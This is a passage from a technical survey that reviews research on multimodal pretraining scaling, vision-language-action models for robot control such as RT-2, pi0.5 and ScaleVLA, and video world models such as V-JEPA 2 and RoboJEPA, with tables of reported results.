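This difference matters because a single model has one size for both language and vision, and the gap between their data needs widens as the model grows. If the best model size N grows with compute C as C^a, and the best number of tokens grows as C^b, then the best number of tokens grows with model size as N^(b/a). The exponent b/a is 0.53/0.47 = 1.13 for language and 0.63/0.37 = 1.70 for vision, so the ratio of visual to language data needed grows as N^0.57. That ratio rises by a factor of about 14 from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, and by a factor of about 51 from 1 billion to 1 trillion.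 A developer would have to train on too little visual data or use a great deal of extra compute.

A mixture of experts narrows the gap. The table gives the fitted exponents for both designs. The growth figures for the mixture of experts come from the same calculation, using its exponents and with N as the number of active parameters.

| Design | Language: size, data | Vision: size, data | Growth in vision's relative data need, 1 to 100 billion parameters | 1 billion to 1 trillion |
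|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.47, 0.53 | 0.37, 0.63 | 14 times | 51 times |
| Mixture of experts | 0.41, 0.59 | 0.36, 0.64 | about 5 times | about 10 times |

Nearly all of the change is on the language side. Language seems to need storage capacity, and a mixture of experts adds it with little extra compute, since the model in these runs used only one-sixteenth of its experts for any one token. More of a growing compute budget can then go into data, as vision requires. Far more of the trained network's experts specialized in text than in images, although the training program encouraged equal use. Most of the experts that handled images or both kinds of data were in the later layers.

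The factor of 51 is a rough estimate, because these fits come from runs of up to about 10²¹ operations, hundreds of times fewer than Chinchilla used, and a small error in an exponent leads to a very different answer at a trillion parameters. The two groups' estimates differ even for text, where researchers have much more experience. The Tencent group, whose experiments come next, also trained mixture-of-experts models but found text exponents of about 0.65 for model size and 0.35 for data, which implies that most of a growing compute budget should go into a larger model.

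### What it costs to match a text-only model

In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked how much more compute a model needs to reach the same text loss when it also learns from images. They trained mixture-of-experts models in six sizes, from 71 million to 3 billion active parameters. They trained every model on 250 billion tokens of text, and some also on 25, 50 or 75 billion multimodal tokens (0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 times the text) from captioned images and illustrated documents.

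This design has no vision encoder. A single layer turns each square of 32 by 32 pixels into a vector, and the transformer itself must learn to interpret the images. The model doesn't generate images. Its training loss covers only text, including text that accompanies images, so the model learns to use an image only where it helps predict the text.

For each ratio, Wu and colleagues fitted a curve of the lowest text loss against compute, then used the curves to find how much compute each mixture needs to reach a given loss.

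| Multimodal tokens per text token | Extra compute if they are simply added | Extra compute needed to match text-only loss | Text compute saved per unit of multimodal compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 4.7% | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 20% | 9.8% | 0.46 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 16.9% | 0.37 |

The last column follows from their figures. If a text-only model uses 1 unit of compute, the mixed model at a ratio of 0.3 reaches the same loss with 1.169 units, 0.899 for text and 0.270 for multimodal data. The 0.270 units replace 0.101 units of text training, or 0.37 per unit. Multimodal data therefore helped with text, but at the two higher ratios each unit of compute used on it replaced less than half a unit of text training, and the return fell as the multimodal share grew.

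Villalobos and colleagues had converted the web's images into an equivalent number of text tokens, and this is one of the few measurements that can support such a conversion. It is rough, because the multimodal tokens include captions and whole illustrated pages, so the saving may have come from their text. The fitted curves also assume that the developer chooses the best model size again for each mixture, so they don't show that a model of fixed size will catch up.

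Adding multimodal data barely changed scores on 16 text tests. The largest model averaged 44.8% without it, and 45.5%, 45.2% and 46.0% at the three ratios. The next largest averaged 37.3% without it, and 36.9%, 37.7% and 36.7% at the same ratios. All these models were trained on the same amount of text, so the mixed ones had up to 30% more training in total, but the extra training brought no consistent gain in general ability.

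### Spatial reasoning without pictures

Scores did seem to improve on one text test. SpatialEval includes puzzles written entirely in words and symbols, such as a maze drawn with characters or a list of places with their directions from one another. At a ratio of 0.3, the largest model scored 41.4%, compared with 36.0% for its text-only counterpart. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can learn about space from pictures and use that knowledge in text, and they report that the advantage grows with model size.

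The advantage varied unevenly with size: 6 points at 340 million active parameters, 9 at 590 million, less than half a point at 874 million and 5.5 at 3 billion. The result for the largest model also depends on when it is measured, because the text-only version scored 40.3% shortly before the end of training and then dropped by more than four points. There does seem to be an effect, but one can't tell from these scores how it changes with size.

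The mixed models might instead have learned about left and right from the words in captions alone. Captions are full of phrases like "a cup to the left of a laptop", and the mixed models were trained on millions of such sentences that were not in the text-only models' training data.

In October, the group tested this in *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) by training pairs of models at the ratio of 0.3. One model in each pair received the images. For the other, they replaced every image vector with the same blank vector and kept the captions, data order, sequence lengths and all settings unchanged. Both models were therefore trained on the same text, so any difference between them must come from the content of the images.

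They gave both models 15 spatial tests, all in text, and averaged the scores over six groups of tasks. The table shows these scores beside the SpatialEval scores from July. The July and October columns use different tests and instructions, so the two models' scores can be compared only within the same month.

| Active parameters | July: text only | July: with multimodal data | October: blanks | October: images |
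|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 28.2% | 27.9% | 15.1% | 15.4% |
| 128 million | 27.9% | 30.2% | 20.7% | 24.3% |
| 340 million | 26.4% | 32.4% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 590 million | 29.9% | 38.9% | 27.0% | 28.1% |
| 874 million | 32.7% | 33.1% | 29.1% | 30.3% |
| 3 billion | 36.0% | 41.4% | 39.9% | 44.3% |

At 3 billion parameters, the model that had seen the images finished 4.4 points ahead, so captions cannot be the whole explanation. The final gap somewhat overstates its advantage, however. Wu and colleagues tested the largest pair 13 times during training. The model that had seen the images led by about 1.9 points on average, and the model with blanks was very slightly ahead in three of the tests. Each model was also trained only once, and another pair with different random starting values might show a larger or smaller gap. It seems most likely that the images gave a real but modest benefit.

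The gains were most consistent in finding objects, following routes and planning, with average leads of 2.9, 3.0 and 5.2 points during training. In geometry, everyday physics and simple relations between objects, the average difference was close to zero.

The planning test, Blocksworld, shows most clearly what changed. The model has to write a series of moves that builds a tower from separate blocks, and a program tests the plan by carrying out the moves. The largest model solved 27.6% of the problems with images and 21.0% with blanks. Among plans that were legal but failed, 73% of those from the model with blanks were too short to have reached the goal, against 44% of those from the model with images. But the model with images broke the rules about twice as often, typically by trying to pick up a block that had another on top of it. It seems to have become better at keeping track of the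 whole tower but not at checking whether each move is allowed.

The same experiment helps explain the savings in the previous table. On plain text, the losses of the two models differed by at most 0.13%, and by almost nothing on average. If blanks worked as well as pictures there, the multimodal data that improved text performance in July probably did so through the words it contained. The pictures did help the model predict their own captions, and blanking them out raised the loss on those words by about 3% in the smallest runs and 8% in the largest.

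The October experiment didn't include a model trained on text alone, so it doesn't show how much the captions, the images and the extra training each contributed to the July improvement.

### Starting together or joining later

Most developers who add vision to a language model still use late fusion, which means attaching a trained vision encoder to an already trained language model. This takes little compute, so the case for native multimodal pretraining depends on whether late fusion produces worse models.

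One of Tong and colleagues' tests comes close to directly comparing training on images from the start with adding them later. They attached an image encoder to the model trained on 520 billion text tokens and trained it briefly on questions about pictures. They gave the same training to the model that had learned from text and images together. The second model answered better with every encoder they tried, but it had also had twice as much pretraining, which may explain part of its lead.

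*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor et al., 2025) made a much broader comparison, with 457 trained models, and found no inherent advantage for late fusion. Designs without a separate encoder did better at small sizes. But "late fusion" here means a design with a separate encoder, and the late-fusion models were also trained from scratch. The result shows that a developer starting from scratch doesn't need a separate encoder, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to discard a good existing language model.

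*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and the University of Oxford, looks partly at when to introduce images during training. The researchers found that models first trained on images late in the process rely on expectations learned from language, a habit they call "vision laziness". Such a model might call a green banana yellow because bananas in text are usually yellow. They also found that knowledge transfers unevenly between language, image understanding and image generation, which fits Tong and colleagues' finding that training on text helps with images more than the reverse. They confirmed their main findings on several mixture-of-experts models with 13.5 billion total parameters, each trained on 2 trillion tokens.

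Moonshot's comparison of adding images early or late in training also favored adding them early, with the largest benefit in visual reasoning. Together, these results make a fair case for introducing images early when the goal is a model that performs well on visual tasks. A developer who mainly wants better text has much less reason to train a new model from scratch, since the controlled comparisons found little effect on text performance.

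### From small models to large ones

These results all come from models that are small by current standards. The largest training run by Tong and colleagues used about 9 × 10²¹ operations under the 6ND rule, and the largest by Wu and colleagues used about 6 × 10²¹. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used about 10²⁵, roughly a thousand times as much. If Aghajanyan and colleagues are right that competition between modalities fades with size, a frontier model would gain more from images than these experiments suggest. But it might gain less, because a model trained on a hundred times as much text has had many more chances to learn from words what it would otherwise learn from images.

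Loss is also too coarse a measure to detect some benefits. The October models had nearly the same loss on text but differed by several points in spatial reasoning, so a study that measured only loss would have missed the one benefit that appeared. Loss averages over every word, and very few words in ordinary text depend on knowing where things are.

These models have been pretrained but have not gone through the reinforcement learning that now follows. Tong and colleagues expect that stage to improve mixed models greatly, especially if it lets them generate images while reasoning. It could equally erase the mixed models' lead of a few points, since text-only models can also train on mazes and block towers, with software checking their answers.

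## Robot control with vision-language-action models

Recordings of robots at work are much scarcer than text or video, because someone usually has to operate a robot to make them. In Tong and colleagues' navigation test, a model needed very little robot data if it trained on enough other material. Developers of vision-language-action models rely on the same kind of transfer to control real robots, taking a model that already handles images and text and training it further to output movements. Advances in language models will improve these robots only to the extent that their ability comes from the starting model rather than from the robot recordings.

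### From camera images to movements

The simplest method represents movements as tokens, as language models do with words. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google DeepMind did this with two existing vision-language models. At each step, the model receives a camera image and is asked what the robot should do to carry out an instruction. It answers with eight numbers. The first signals whether the task is finished, the next six give the change in the gripper's position and rotation, and the last sets how far the gripper opens. The developers divide the range of each of the seven movement quantities into 256 equal intervals and give each interval a token, so they can train the model with the ordinary next-token loss.

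One training example pairs picking up a chocolate bar with the numbers 1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255. Suppose the gripper can move up to 10 cm in either direction at each step. Each interval then covers about 0.08 cm, and 128, 124 and 136 mean movements of roughly 0, −0.3 and +0.7 cm along the three axes.

Generating actions as tokens is slow because the model has to produce the tokens one after another. The largest RT-2, with 55 billion parameters, ran on a cloud service and produced one to three actions per second. Many newer systems add a second, smaller network that produces a whole series of movements at once, using flow matching, the method Tong and colleagues used for images.

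One of these systems is π0.5, which the US start-up Physical Intelligence built in 2025 for two-armed robots on wheels. One control step works as follows (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025, *π0.5*).

1. The model receives images from four cameras, the positions of the robot's joints and a command such as "clean the bedroom".
2. It writes the next subtask as text, for example "pick up the pillow".
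3. The movement network, or "action expert", starts with random numbers for the next 50 positions of the robot. Each position has 18 or 19 values, which cover the arms, grippers, torso and wheels, so there are about 900 numbers in all.
4. In ten rounds, the action expert turns these numbers into a smooth movement that fits the subtask and the images from the front and wrist cameras.
5. Simple controllers drive the motors towards the 50 positions at a rate of 50 per second. No separate software plans a path or checks for collisions.

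The model then takes new images and plans again. It chooses subtasks less often than it plans movements.

### RT-2 and unfamiliar objects

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, calls RT-2 the "GPT-3 moment" of robotics in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026). Google collected RT-2's robot data with 13 robots in an office kitchen over 17 months. RT-1, an earlier Google model with only 35 million parameters, was trained on the same data but was not built on a vision-language model.

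In about 6,000 trials, Brohan and colleagues found no real difference between RT-2 and RT-1 on familiar tasks, with success rates of 91% and 92%. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 averaged 62% and RT-1 32%. The gap was wider for commands that used ideas missing from the robot data, such as moving a banana to the sum of two plus one, or a can to a picture of Taylor Swift. The best version of RT-2 succeeded in 60% of these trials, compared with 17% for RT-1.

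RT-2 is also far larger than RT-1, which might explain the difference. Brohan and colleagues therefore trained the same network with and without its earlier vision-language training. The table shows average success in unfamiliar conditions.

| Size of RT-2 | No earlier training | Earlier training, then robot data | Earlier training, then robot and web data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion parameters | 9% | 42% | 44% |
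| 55 billion parameters | not tested | 52% | 63% |

The large network without earlier training did much worse than the small RT-1 network, probably because it had too many parameters for so little robot data. The 33-point gain in the first row therefore overstates the practical benefit, since a developer with only robot data would not choose that network. Compared with RT-1, the smaller RT-2 gained 10 to 12 points and the larger one gained 20 to 30.

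RT-2 did not learn any new motions from web data. It could identify which object to pick up, but it did badly at gripping things by the handle, wiping with a towel and folding, which its robot data had not covered well.

### π0.5 in homes it had never seen

Physical Intelligence recorded about 400 hours of wheeled robots doing chores in about 100 homes. These recordings supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training its π0.5 model. The rest came from stationary robot arms in other homes, many kinds of robot in laboratories, and web images with captions, questions and marked objects. The company also labelled the robot recordings with subtasks. For the second stage, it dropped the laboratory data and added sessions in which a person talked the robot through a chore step by step.

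Black and colleagues then tested the robot in three real homes that were not in the training data, with ten trials per task. They report that it consistently succeeded at putting away dishes, laundry and other items, in tasks that mostly took two to five minutes. The scores give credit for partial progress, so a robot that puts half the dishes into the sink gets about 50%. The robot sometimes failed to open drawers with unfamiliar handles, its arm sometimes blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, and it could get stuck opening and closing the same drawer.

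Performance generally rose with the number of places in the training data. The developers trained versions on recordings from 3 to 104 places, using the same number of distinct examples for each. The version trained on 104 places performed about as well as one trained on recordings from the test homes themselves. But without the data from other robots and the web, even a version trained on the test homes performed much worse.

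Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π0.5* (2025) gives figures for a simpler test, in which the robot had to pick the named object out of five and put it in the right place.

| Training data | Success with familiar kinds of object | Success with unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 82% | 74% |
| Without laboratory data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
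| Without fixed arms in other homes | 57% | 31% |

The two columns come from slightly different tasks, so only comparisons within a column are fair. Web data made no difference on familiar objects but added 20 points on unfamiliar ones. Data from other robots helped more in both columns. Surprisingly, it even helped the robot choose the right object, which seems to depend on language. Without data from the fixed arms, the robot chose correctly only 33% of the time among unfamiliar objects, not far above the 20% expected from guessing.

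Every version in the table started from PaliGemma, a Google vision-language model that had already learned from web images and text. The experiment removed only the extra web data that the developers mixed in later, so it must understate what the web contributes overall. The results therefore don't show that the web contributes less than other robots do.

General knowledge was also not enough for planning chores. When Black and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the subtasks from a list, the robot performed worse than with any other planner they tried. It performed best when π0.5 chose the subtasks itself, slightly better than when a human expert chose them.

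### A larger language model with the same robot data

If robots gain from better language models, replacing the language model with a better one should help even when the robot data stays the same. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ScaleVLA* with six vision-language models, ranging from 2 billion parameters to the 552 billion of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They froze each model, attached an untrained movement network of the same design, and trained only that network, using the same demonstrations each time.

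The table shows success rates on two sets of simulated tabletop tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. "Goal" tests whether the robot follows different instructions, and "Long" tests whether it can complete tasks with several steps.

| Demonstrations per task | Goal, 2 billion | Goal, 552 billion | Long, 2 billion | Long, 552 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.4% | 77.4% | 24.0% | 62.2% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 87.8% | 56.0% | 75.0% |
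| 25 | 85.2% | 97.6% | 69.6% | 84.6% |
| 50 | 85.6% | 95.4% | 82.4% | 86.8% |

With five demonstrations per task, the largest model led by 38 points on both Goal and Long. With 50, it led by 10 points on Goal and 4 on Long. On Goal, but not on Long, it did better with 10 demonstrations than the small model did with 50. When robot data is scarce, a better starting model can evidently replace a good deal of it.

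Size alone may not explain the lead of DeepSeek's model. The models with 2 to 32 billion parameters all scored between 43% and 46% on RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, with 100 demonstrations per task, while DeepSeek's model scored 54.9%. On LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects and surroundings after training, DeepSeek's model scored 45.1%, but Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL did worse than the 2-billion-parameter version. DeepSeek's model also differs in its design and training data, and it turned each observation into 568 tokens where the others used 212, so it may have received more detail.

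Yu and colleagues also had a real two-armed robot plug in a phone charger. It succeeded in 9 of 10 trials with DeepSeek's model and in 4 of 10 with a 2-billion-parameter model. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would turn up about 6% of the time. With the vision-language part of π0.5, which is also small but had trained on a lot of robot data, the robot succeeded in 8 of 10. When the researchers moved the charger or the socket, it succeeded in 8 of 15 trials with DeepSeek's model, 5 with the 2-billion-parameter model and 7 with the π0.5 component. In these trials, the small model trained on robot data did nearly as well as the far larger one. In the simulated tests, DeepSeek's model needed four high-end GPUs, while the small ones needed one each.

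### Scaling laws for robot data

Several groups report that robots improve steadily with more recordings, much as language models improve with more text. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes training a 5-billion-parameter model on an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of about 20,000 hours of recordings, which people made with hand-held grippers instead of robots. The model's error in predicting movements fell with each increase in data. Error also fell as model size rose from 2 to 5 to 10 billion parameters, but by less, partly because the data grew eightfold and the models only fivefold.

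*A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) measured the success rate on 25 tasks instead of prediction error. The rate rose as the training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, and the trend was similar for each of three types of robot. *RDGen* (2026) cites GEN-0 and GEN-1, two models from the start-up Generalist AI, as further evidence that more data and compute improve robots predictably.

Success rate is a more useful measure than error in predicting movements. In the charger experiment, the 2-billion-parameter model and DeepSeek's model had similar errors, but one succeeded less than half as often as the other. A law that predicts the error, like the Chinchilla law for text, may therefore be a poor guide to what a robot can do.

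Even the larger of these collections is small. Its 20,000 hours come to 3.6 billion steps at 50 control steps per second, while DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens. Steps and tokens are different units, but the comparison probably overstates the amount of robot data, because consecutive steps are so alike. Some companies hope to make up for the shortage with videos of people. Dyna Robotics (2026) says it pretrained its DYNA-2 model on more than a million hours of video filmed from the wearer's point of view, and claims in a press release to have found the "first true scaling law in robotics". If the claim holds up, robots will be able to learn from a much cheaper source of data, though that source is still not text.

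Better training methods can also get more out of the same data. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) presents VLAct, a method designed to preserve a model's general knowledge of images and language while it learns movements. Using only public data and 16 GPUs, VLAct produced results competitive with those of other systems, most of which had industrial backing.

### The models of 2026 and paid work

Physical Intelligence released the robot model π0.7 in April. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it combines a 4-billion-parameter language model from Google with an 860-million-parameter action expert. The company reports that in its own tests, π0.7 matched models trained for a single task, such as operating an espresso machine, and folded laundry with a pair of industrial arms. The company had recordings of smaller robots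 folding laundry, but none of these arms doing so. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) calls the laundry result one of the "first signs" that a robot model can recombine skills to solve new problems.

Google DeepMind released two models in the second half of the year. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says the first controls a humanoid robot "from feet to fingertips". Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, notes that the model's dexterity still lagged. In November, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced the second as the company's "most capable" model of this kind. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) lists dexterity, reliability and faster learning among the new model's aims. These descriptions indicate what the company was working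 on, but a buyer would need success rates on named tasks to judge the models.

There is even less evidence from paid work. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026) reports that the company's partners already use its models to fold laundry and pack orders. In October the company began offering its latest models to other developers, who upload their own recordings, fine-tune a model and run it over the internet. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows robots at customers' sites, including one belonging to Actor, a company in Utah. The Actor video plays at double speed.

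Customers are evidently trying these models, but to show that the robots are worth their cost, a company would have to publish how many are working, for how many hours, and how often a person must step in. Waymo's mileage is a similar record for driving. The need to upload recordings and fine-tune also suggests that a general robot model is not yet ready to start most new jobs without help.

### Controlling a robot without robot training

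In June 2026 Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out that chatbots can't pick up a coffee mug. The geometry, the hand's motion and its contact with the cup make the task "much more complex than just predicting the next word", he said in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). By September, researchers were using the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra to control robots directly, without changing its parameters.

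*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that Astra beat existing methods, including specialised robot models, by wide margins. It did especially well when it had more steps than usual, because it could detect a failed action and try something else. It was better at specifying where the gripper should go than at setting the angle of each joint. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) found that Astra could also use depth measurements, demonstrations and touch-sensor signals, but still had trouble turning its reasoning into safe, efficient and reliable action.

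Speed is a serious obstacle. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports that Astra needed 250 calls, averaging about 40 seconds each, to move a simulated robot around for 30 seconds. The researchers paused the simulation during these calls, which took nearly three hours in total. Astra also struggled to coordinate the fingers of a robot hand. On a set of gripper tasks, the team had Astra correct the robot's targets and prepare each contact while π0.5 carried out the fast movements. Together they succeeded 48% of the time and used 12.5 million tokens per attempt, compared with 22.6 million when Astra worked alone.

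A slow model can sometimes write a fast program to do the work. In *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026), Astra had to press lift buttons with a robot arm, and without being asked it wrote a short program that used the camera image to adjust the arm's movement. Giving it the robot's exact dimensions and camera details cut the average time by 57% in simulation. Astra had therefore been slower partly because it lacked basic information about the robot, which a developer can supply as text.

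These results support the view that general pretraining supplies much of a robot's ability to understand commands, choose objects and recover from mistakes. They do not show that text pretraining alone would be enough, because Astra and all the starting models above were also trained on images. RT-2's comparison removed text and image training together, and none of the later experiments separated them.

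Suitable robot data still matters for fast movements and delicate contact. On five simulated tasks for two robot hands, Yu and colleagues quote a published average success rate of 10.1% for π0.5, which was trained on robots with simple grippers. Diffusion Policy, a method that does not build on a language model, averaged 16.0%. Yu and colleagues' models, which had no earlier robot training, scored 32% to 42% after learning from 100 human demonstrations of each task. The movement network's design and training may explain some of that difference. Even with the largest language model, more than half of the attempts failed.

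## World models trained on video, from V-JEPA 2 to Genie 3

A vision-language-action model learns to produce movements like those in the recordings it was trained on, whereas a world model predicts how an environment will change, particularly after a given action. A robot with a world model can compare the predicted results of many movements and carry out the best one. Yann LeCun has long argued that AI needs such models and that they should learn mainly from video.

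### LeCun's argument

LeCun's case runs roughly as follows.

1. Text is a thin record of the world. In July 2026 he told a conference in Paris that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online, according to Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*.
2. Video is a much richer record, but parts of it are unpredictable, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. A model that has to predict every pixel wastes capacity on these details.
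3. To act well in an unfamiliar situation, an agent has to predict the consequences of its actions.

He concludes that a system should learn to predict an abstract representation of what comes next, without the unpredictable details, and should plan with those predictions.

Predicting pixels is a problem when details are unpredictable. Suppose a leaf's movement will turn a pixel black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. A model that minimises squared error does best by predicting 0.5, a grey that never occurs, and its average error cannot fall below 0.25 however long it trains. Flow-matching generators avoid the grey by producing one of the possible outcomes, but they still need capacity to model the leaf.

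### Predicting vectors instead of pixels

LeCun's alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a vector that represents a piece of data. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), including LeCun, describe a version for video that they built at Meta.

1. The training program cuts a short clip into blocks, each covering 16 by 16 pixels over two frames. A clip of 16 frames at 256 by 256 pixels gives 8 × 16 × 16 = 2,048 blocks. The program hides some of them.
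2. An encoder turns the visible blocks into vectors.
3. A smaller network, the predictor, receives these vectors and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts a vector for each hidden block.
4. A second copy of the encoder, the target encoder, processes the complete clip and produces the vectors that the predictor was supposed to predict.
5. The program measures the absolute difference between the predicted and target vectors, counting only the hidden blocks, and adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce it.

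The loss is therefore

L = ‖P(m, E(x)) − E′(y)‖₁

where x is the visible part of the clip, y is the complete clip, m gives the positions of the hidden blocks, E is the encoder, P is the predictor and E′ is the target encoder.

Because the loss compares vectors, the encoder can reduce it by leaving out unpredictable details. If it leaves out too much, the vectors become useless. In the extreme case, called collapse, the encoder produces the same vector for every clip, so the predictor is always right and the loss is zero.

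V-JEPA 2 prevents collapse by never adjusting the target encoder to reduce the loss. Instead, the target encoder's parameters θ′ slowly follow the encoder's parameters θ:

θ′ ← aθ′ + (1 − a)θ

with a slightly below 1. If a is 0.999, each step moves the target encoder a thousandth of the way towards the encoder. Training therefore cannot make the task easier by quickly simplifying the targets. This works in practice, but it is a heuristic. A newer design called LeWorldModel has no target encoder and adds a penalty to the loss to keep the vectors from becoming constant, as *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) explains. *LeVJEPA* (2026) also aims to do without such heuristics when pretraining on video.

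### Planning robot movements with V-JEPA 2

Meta trained V-JEPA 2, an encoder with 1 billion parameters, on about 22 million videos and images, including more than a million hours of video. It was very good at recognising motion. On Something-Something v2, a test of recognising what people do with objects, a small classifier attached to V-JEPA 2 scored 77.3%, compared with 49.9% for SigLIP 2, the image encoder that Tong and colleagues used. On ImageNet, which only requires recognising still images, SigLIP 2 was ahead by 88.0% to 85.1%. The two encoders had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture.

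The encoder had not yet learned anything about the effects of actions. Meta froze it and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. The recordings included failed attempts, and Meta used no labels for the task or for success. The predictor receives the vectors for the current camera image, the gripper's position and a proposed movement, and predicts the vectors for the next image. Meta calls this model V-JEPA 2-AC, for "action-conditioned".

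To choose a movement, the system goes through these steps.

1. It encodes the current camera image and a photograph of the goal.
2. It draws 800 random movements from a bell-shaped distribution.
3. For each movement, the predictor computes the vectors that should follow, and the system measures their distance from the goal's vectors.
4. It keeps the movements with the smallest distances, centres the distribution on them and draws again. After ten rounds it settles on the centre.
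5. The robot carries out the movement, takes a new image and plans again.

In one test, the gripper had to move 10 cm sideways. The model predicted that a movement of about 5 cm would bring it closest to the goal, so the direction was right but the length was only half of what was needed. Replanning after every movement corrects much of this kind of error.

Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories absent from the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a 2024 vision-language-action model, and in one laboratory also with Cosmos, a video generator from NVIDIA.

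| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, one lab | V-JEPA 2-AC, same lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% | not reported | 60% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% | not reported | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
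| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

More robot data cannot explain V-JEPA 2-AC's lead over Octo, which was trained on more than a million robot recordings and then on the entire collection from which V-JEPA 2-AC's 62 hours were taken. But the two systems differ in almost everything else, including whether they plan, so the result is good evidence for V-JEPA 2-AC as a whole but only weak evidence for any one part of it.

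The system also needed a lot of human help. For pick-and-place tasks, someone had to supply two extra photographs, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The robot switched from one photograph to the next after a fixed number of movements. The extra photographs probably explain why the robot succeeded more often at the whole task with a cup than at grasping alone, for which it received a single photograph. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Each movement took 16 seconds to plan, so planning the 18 movements of one pick-and-place task took almost five minutes.

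V-JEPA 2 can also help robots that don't plan in this way. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) added V-JEPA 2's vectors to a vision-language-action model and raised its success rate by 7.4% on LIBERO, the simulated tabletop benchmark. On a real robot, the combined model beat the original while using a fifth as many recordings.

### Larger predictors and typed instructions

In October 2026 Meta published a larger successor, *RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2026). *RoboJEPA* kept an updated V-JEPA encoder frozen and trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot. The data included 6,692 hours of recorded actions, more than a hundred times as much as V-JEPA 2-AC had.

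They found a scaling law for the error in predicting nine steps ahead:

L(C) = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

C is the training compute, E is the error that remains however much compute is used, and the other constants are fitted. The fit to models with up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the larger models. For real robot recordings in new scenes, the fitted constants give errors of roughly 0.29 at 10²⁰ operations, 0.26 at 10²¹, 0.23 at 10²² and 0.22 at 10²³, which is close to the E of 0.218. More compute would therefore bring little improvement with the same data and method. Training the models to predict further ahead lowered E.

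In simulation, abilities appeared in a regular order as training compute increased. Models could move the gripper to a position after about 10²⁰ training operations, and could do so while holding an object after about 3 × 10²⁰. Getting around an obstacle took 10²¹ to 10²², and no model could push an object towards a target until about 10²². These world models improve with scale, as language models do, although they are trained on different data.

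Zholus and colleagues gave a real robot arm only one photograph of the finished task. They also tested π0.5 and an earlier model from the same family, π0-FAST. The table shows success rates.

| Model | Goal | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | text | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | text | 5% | 0% | 53% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion | image | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion | image | 67% | 50% | 27% |

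The π models did best on the hardest task, perhaps because their robot data was mostly picking and placing and rarely included the word "lift". A planner given a photograph doesn't depend on wording, which helps explain RoboJEPA's lead on the two simpler tasks. A photograph also conveys more than a short instruction, so the comparison is only a rough guide to which approach is better. RoboJEPA's 27% is lower than V-JEPA 2-AC's results on picking and placing, but V-JEPA 2-AC was given the intermediate photographs.

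*Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (November 2026) replaced the distance between vectors with an estimate of how likely a movement is, given the goal. On five tasks with a small robot arm, this method succeeded in 85 of 100 trials when a photograph showed the goal. A model that used the older method with the same data succeeded in 60, so the new method probably caused most of the gain. With a typed instruction instead of a photograph, the new method succeeded in 94 trials. Planning took 1.2 seconds on the same type of graphics card that V-JEPA 2-AC used. The method largely removes two of V-JEPA 2's practical drawbacks, although the model first had to train on 200 recordings from that arm.

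### Genie 3 and other models that generate the scene

Other world models produce viewable images. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from 2025, turns a written description into a photorealistic environment, generating each new view in response to the user's actions. Its main use is to give AI agents places to practise. According to Transformer, an agent can stay in one of these worlds for only a few minutes and can do little besides walk around and jump. The controls are camera movements and a single general "interact" button.

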